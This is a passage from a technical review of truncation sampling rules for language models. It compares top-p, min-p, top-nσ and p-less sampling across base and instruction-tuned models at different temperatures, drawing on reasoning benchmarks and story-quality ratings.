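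Greedy decoding from hyperfitted models had an average MAUVE score of 0.83 across a Llama and a Gemma model with two to three billion parameters, compared with 0.68 for min-p sampling from the original models. But the benefit varied by model and type of text. Full hyperfitting reduced repetition in Qwen2.5-1.5B only from 66% to 65%. The hyperfitted Llama model scored above 0.9 on writing prompts and news but only 0.27 on fiction. Li and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the evidence that readers prefer hyperfitted text still comes from the original study.

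## Whether truncation still helps instruction-tuned models

Most of the experiments so far used base models, many of them versions of GPT-2. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further, usually first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then to produce responses that people or a scoring model prefer. The first stage still minimises cross-entropy, though on selected responses instead of general text. The second stage scores the model's own output, so it can penalise rare nonsense that barely affects perplexity. Tuned models might therefore need truncation less.

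### How tuning narrows the choice of words

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many options a model has as it writes. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token of the model's own output:

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $Y_{1:N}$ is a response of $N$ tokens. Like perplexity, the branching factor can be read as a number of equally likely options.

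Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a response the gap could be tenfold, for instance 1.2 instead of 12. If a model had only two options at each step, a branching factor of 1.2 would mean probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%. Top-p with $p=0.95$ would then always choose the more likely option, as greedy decoding does.

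Yang and colleagues find a low branching factor in tuned models and conclude that the choice of sampler matters little because there is little left to cut. But they measured the branching factor after applying top-p with $p=0.9$, which can remove up to a tenth of the probability at every step. The low value therefore shows that few tokens survive truncation, but not how much nonsense truncation removed.

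Their test on science and mathematics questions is more direct, because it includes sampling without truncation. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models gained from top-p with $p=0.9$:

| Model | Gain at temperature 0.6 | Gain at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.5 | 7.0 |
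| Llama 8B, tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.6 | 3.0 |

At a temperature of 1.0, truncation helped the base models more than the instruction-tuned ones, as the theory predicts, but the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama still gained 7 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 to 5 points, so no single gain is certain.

Much of the narrowing can come from supervised fine-tuning, which still minimises cross-entropy. In one series of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only to 2.17. In the OLMo 2 models, supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect at 7 billion parameters, but preference training did at 13 billion. The narrowing therefore comes from training on similar responses as well as from abandoning the perplexity objective.

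The narrowing is also easy to undo. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply in both base and tuned models, then fell again as the models generated more text. So a tuned model may have a small tail after ordinary text and a much larger one after a mistake.

### Thirteen tuned models at ordinary temperatures

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) is the largest test of truncation on tuned models. It covers 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to reason in writing before answering 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. La Rosa sampled each answer three times at temperatures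 of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. All the experiments together produced 232,700 graded responses.

Without truncation, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa calls the two groups fragile and robust.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
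| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B (robust) | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 4B (robust) | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |

The fragile models' additional errors came from responses that ran to the length limit or gave no readable answer, not from worse reasoning. The share of responses that failed in these ways rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed but wrong answers stayed level or fell. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B began a sensible solution to an accounting problem and ended in a string of unrelated words, including "sieve", "sediment" and "conduit". At temperature 1.3, only 19 of its 150 responses finished with an answer in the required form, but 79% of those were right, the same as with greedy decoding on those questions.

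This resembles the smoothed 5-gram model, which could not recover from a single bad token. It also explains why the models lost less on GSM8K, where answers were about half as long. At a temperature of 1.3, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to GSM8K reached the length limit, compared with 86% on MMLU-Pro. If every token had the same chance of derailing the text, about one in 300, the typical answer lengths would give rates of 51% on GSM8K and 74% on MMLU-Pro.

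A modest rise in temperature can make invalid tokens much more likely. In the earlier example from Verine and colleagues' simplified model, a temperature of 1.3 raises the chance of drawing an invalid token from one in 1,000 to about one in 42.

To rule out a software fault as the cause of the collapse, La Rosa reran Llama 3.2 3B in a different program at full precision. The model lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 38 and 37 in the main test. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were tuned from the same base model, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. Tuning therefore does not reliably remove the tail, and how much harm the tail still does can depend heavily on the kind of tuning.

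### When truncation raises accuracy

Ten of the models also answered the questions with top-p ($p=0.95$), top-k ($k=40$), min-p (0.05) and a newer rule, top-nσ. Top-nσ works on the logits. It keeps every token whose logit lies within $n$ standard deviations of the highest one:

$$A=\{v: z_v\ge \max_u z_u-n\sigma\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the logits. Temperature divides the logits and $\sigma$ by the same number, so the kept set is the same at every temperature. With $n=1$, the value La Rosa used, the rule keeps two of the seven tokens in the toy distribution. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) objects that $\sigma$ depends on the whole vocabulary, including the noisy tail, and proposes looking instead for a sharp drop among the leading logits.

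On six robust models, no truncation rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest of 96 differences was a gain of 3.3 points. The upper confidence bound on the largest true gain was 9.0 points, which rules out a dramatic benefit but not a moderate one.

On the fragile models, every rule helped at a temperature of 1.3. These are some of the MMLU-Pro results, in per cent:

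| Model and temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Top-k | Min-p | Top-nσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 1.0 | 58.7 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 1.3 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 1.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
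| Gemma 3 12B, 1.3 | 60.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 65.8 |

The best rule for each fragile model brought its accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Removing the tail prevented most of the collapse, which is strong evidence that the tail caused it.

Llama 3.1 8B is an important exception to the claim that truncation makes no difference at ordinary settings. At temperature 1.0, where sampling without truncation is ancestral sampling, min-p and top-nσ each raised the model's accuracy by about 11 points. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 produced most of the same gain without truncation.

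Top-p did worst for this model at a temperature of 1.3 because it was applied after the temperature. The temperature had already enlarged the tail, so keeping 95% of the probability meant keeping much of the tail. When La Rosa applied top-p first, accuracy was 37.5% instead of 16.0%. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points in the main group of models.

Even the robust models lost much of their accuracy at higher temperatures. La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models, and with plain sampling each eventually lost more than half its accuracy on both tests. Top-nσ prevented this throughout, while top-p only delayed it in half of the cases. Robust models therefore tolerate only so much flattening of the token distribution, and a truncation rule may be essential at a temperature of 1.7 even if it seems useless at 1.0.

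The study's main weakness is its small number of questions. All 50 from MMLU-Pro were about business, because the test is sorted by subject. However, a second set covering all 14 subjects again showed a far larger drop for Llama 3.1 8B than for two robust models. La Rosa also tried only one setting of each rule and kept the models' extended reasoning mode off.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure of text, because a response with an absurd word in the middle still counts as correct if it ends with the right letter. Models in Cetoli's experiment sometimes reached the right answer despite planted words. Reasoning about a problem with one answer leaves less room for varied wording than a story does. La Rosa's results are therefore weak evidence about whether a reader would notice the difference.

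### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became the best-known test case for whether a better truncation rule can still improve current models. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it beat other rules on reasoning tests and in creative writing, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose reanalysis of the human ratings appeared earlier, also examined the rest of the evidence and concluded that it did not support this claim.

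The benchmark results of Nguyen and colleagues do show that truncation of some kind can help tuned models. These are their accuracies on GSM8K for tuned Llama models, with all the sampled results at a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | No truncation | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 40.2% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.6% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
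| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 84.9% |

Min-p and top-p both improved on ancestral sampling by 5 to 11 points, which agrees with La Rosa's finding that Llama models are fragile. The difference between the two rules was much smaller and changed sign for the 3-billion-parameter model. Greedy decoding beat every sampled result in the table. At a temperature of 0.7, both rules raised the largest model's score by less than 2 points.

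Schaeffer and colleagues ran a broader test on GSM8K, using nine models in both base and tuned versions and four samplers (plain, top-k, top-p and min-p) at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Each truncation rule had six settings. A sampler with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, so they drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler and averaged the best score over 150 repetitions.

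Schaeffer and colleagues report that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on two tuned Gemma 2 models.

The two groups partly addressed different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at a fixed temperature, which is useful for someone who has already decided on a high one. Schaeffer and colleagues let every sampler use its best temperature, a better comparison for users who only want correct answers. On mathematics the best temperatures tend to be low, where truncation has little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the same near-tie between samplers in base models, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

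Min-p still has an advantage at high temperatures despite the criticism, but its practical value is doubtful for tasks with a correct answer. Mistral 7B scored 18.4% on GSM8K with min-p at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.7% with top-p at the same temperature, but it scored 39.4% with greedy decoding.

### Stories by tuned models

Truncation was originally used for open-ended writing, where the evidence that it helps instruction-tuned models is mixed. In a test that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the tuned model openchat-3.5 responded to about 700 creative-writing requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one from ancestral sampling. At a temperature of 1, the best min-p setting won 52.0% of the comparisons, while two other min-p settings and three top-p settings each won between 50.1% and 50.4%. The margin of error was 3.7 points, so none of the rules clearly beat ancestral sampling.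 Correcting for the judge's bias toward longer texts raised the best of these min-p settings to 55.1%, a significant lead. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original comparison reported the higher of two min-p scores but the lower of two top-p scores, and that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p.

The second human study by Nguyen and colleagues shows the effect of temperature more starkly. Readers rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality from 1 to 10. Untruncated sampling appeared twice, once with each group of settings:

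| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, 0.9 | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 and 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.20 | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03 and 1.30 | 7.37 | 1.37 | 7.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 and 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 5.80 | 1.27 |

At a temperature of 1, top-p at 0.9 had the lowest rating. The other ratings differed by little more than their standard errors of about 0.3, so truncation showed no clear advantage over ancestral sampling. At a temperature of 2, untruncated text was worthless, and two of the truncation rules restored its quality completely. But readers saw only one story for each setting, so they would probably have missed a fault that spoils one story in ten. They were also lenient in the first study, where they gave ratings of 7 to 8 to an incoherent passage sampled at a temperature of 3.

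Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, found a larger benefit at a temperature of 1. Their rule has no setting to tune. It keeps every token whose probability is at least

$$\sum_v P(v)^2$$

which is the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token. On the toy distribution this threshold is 0.33, so only the leading token survives. With ten thousand equally likely tokens it is 0.0001, and the rule keeps them all.

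They had tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write stories for 100 prompts, and an automatic judge compared the stories with ancestral samples. The scores below are win rates at a temperature of 1, corrected for length:

| Rule | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Eta | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Top-p | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Min-p | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Mirostat | 56.9% | 62.3% |
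| p-less | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Every rule won more than half of its comparisons. With 100 prompts, chance alone would often move a win rate by 5 points, so the lower win rates are weak evidence of an improvement, though the higher ones are hard to attribute to chance. All the rules in a column were compared against the same ancestral samples, so their results are not independent, and an unusually poor set of samples would have raised every rule's win rate.

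Tan and colleagues also report that human ratings of the Llama stories showed the same trend as the automatic ratings. Their models are small and date from 2023, which may be why truncation helped them more than it helped Llama 3 70B in the human study. On this evidence, some tuned models still produce visibly worse stories with ancestral sampling than with truncation, while for others readers can't tell the difference.

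### Default settings and further training

Whether this affects ordinary users depends on their default settings. In July 2026, La Rosa found that the default temperature was 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic programming interfaces, and 0.8 in llama.cpp. The last is a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Mistral's documentation suggested 0.15 for its tuned models. Most of the fragile models start to collapse above this range, but Llama 3.1 8B had already lost accuracy at 1.0.

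The llama.cpp server also truncates by default, with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, before applying the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues report that Unsloth, a company that distributes compressed models, recommends min-p at 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to counteract very rare tokens. They add that this particularly benefits a version compressed to 1.58 bits per weight. Compression could plausibly add errors to the tail, but La Rosa found that reducing models to about 3 bits per weight did not change which ones were fragile.

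Truncation can also affect how developers tune a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Nguyen and colleagues describe one project that generated training data from Llama 3.1 8B with min-p at 0.3 and a temperature of 1.5, which made the responses more varied without reducing accuracy.

There is a mathematical catch. Many of these methods reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model, and weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. These weights should average 1. If the older version drew its tokens from a truncated distribution with kept set $A$, and the program computes the ratio from the untruncated probabilities, the average is instead

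$$\sum_{v\in A}\frac{P_{\text{old}}(v)}{Z_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{new}}(v)}{P_{\text{old}}(v)}=\frac{Z_{\text{new}}}{Z_{\text{old}}}$$

where each $Z$ is the probability that a version gives to the tokens in $A$. The average drifts away from 1 whenever training moves probability into or out of the kept set. Storing the kept set for each step, and rescaling both versions over the same tokens, brings it back to exactly 1.
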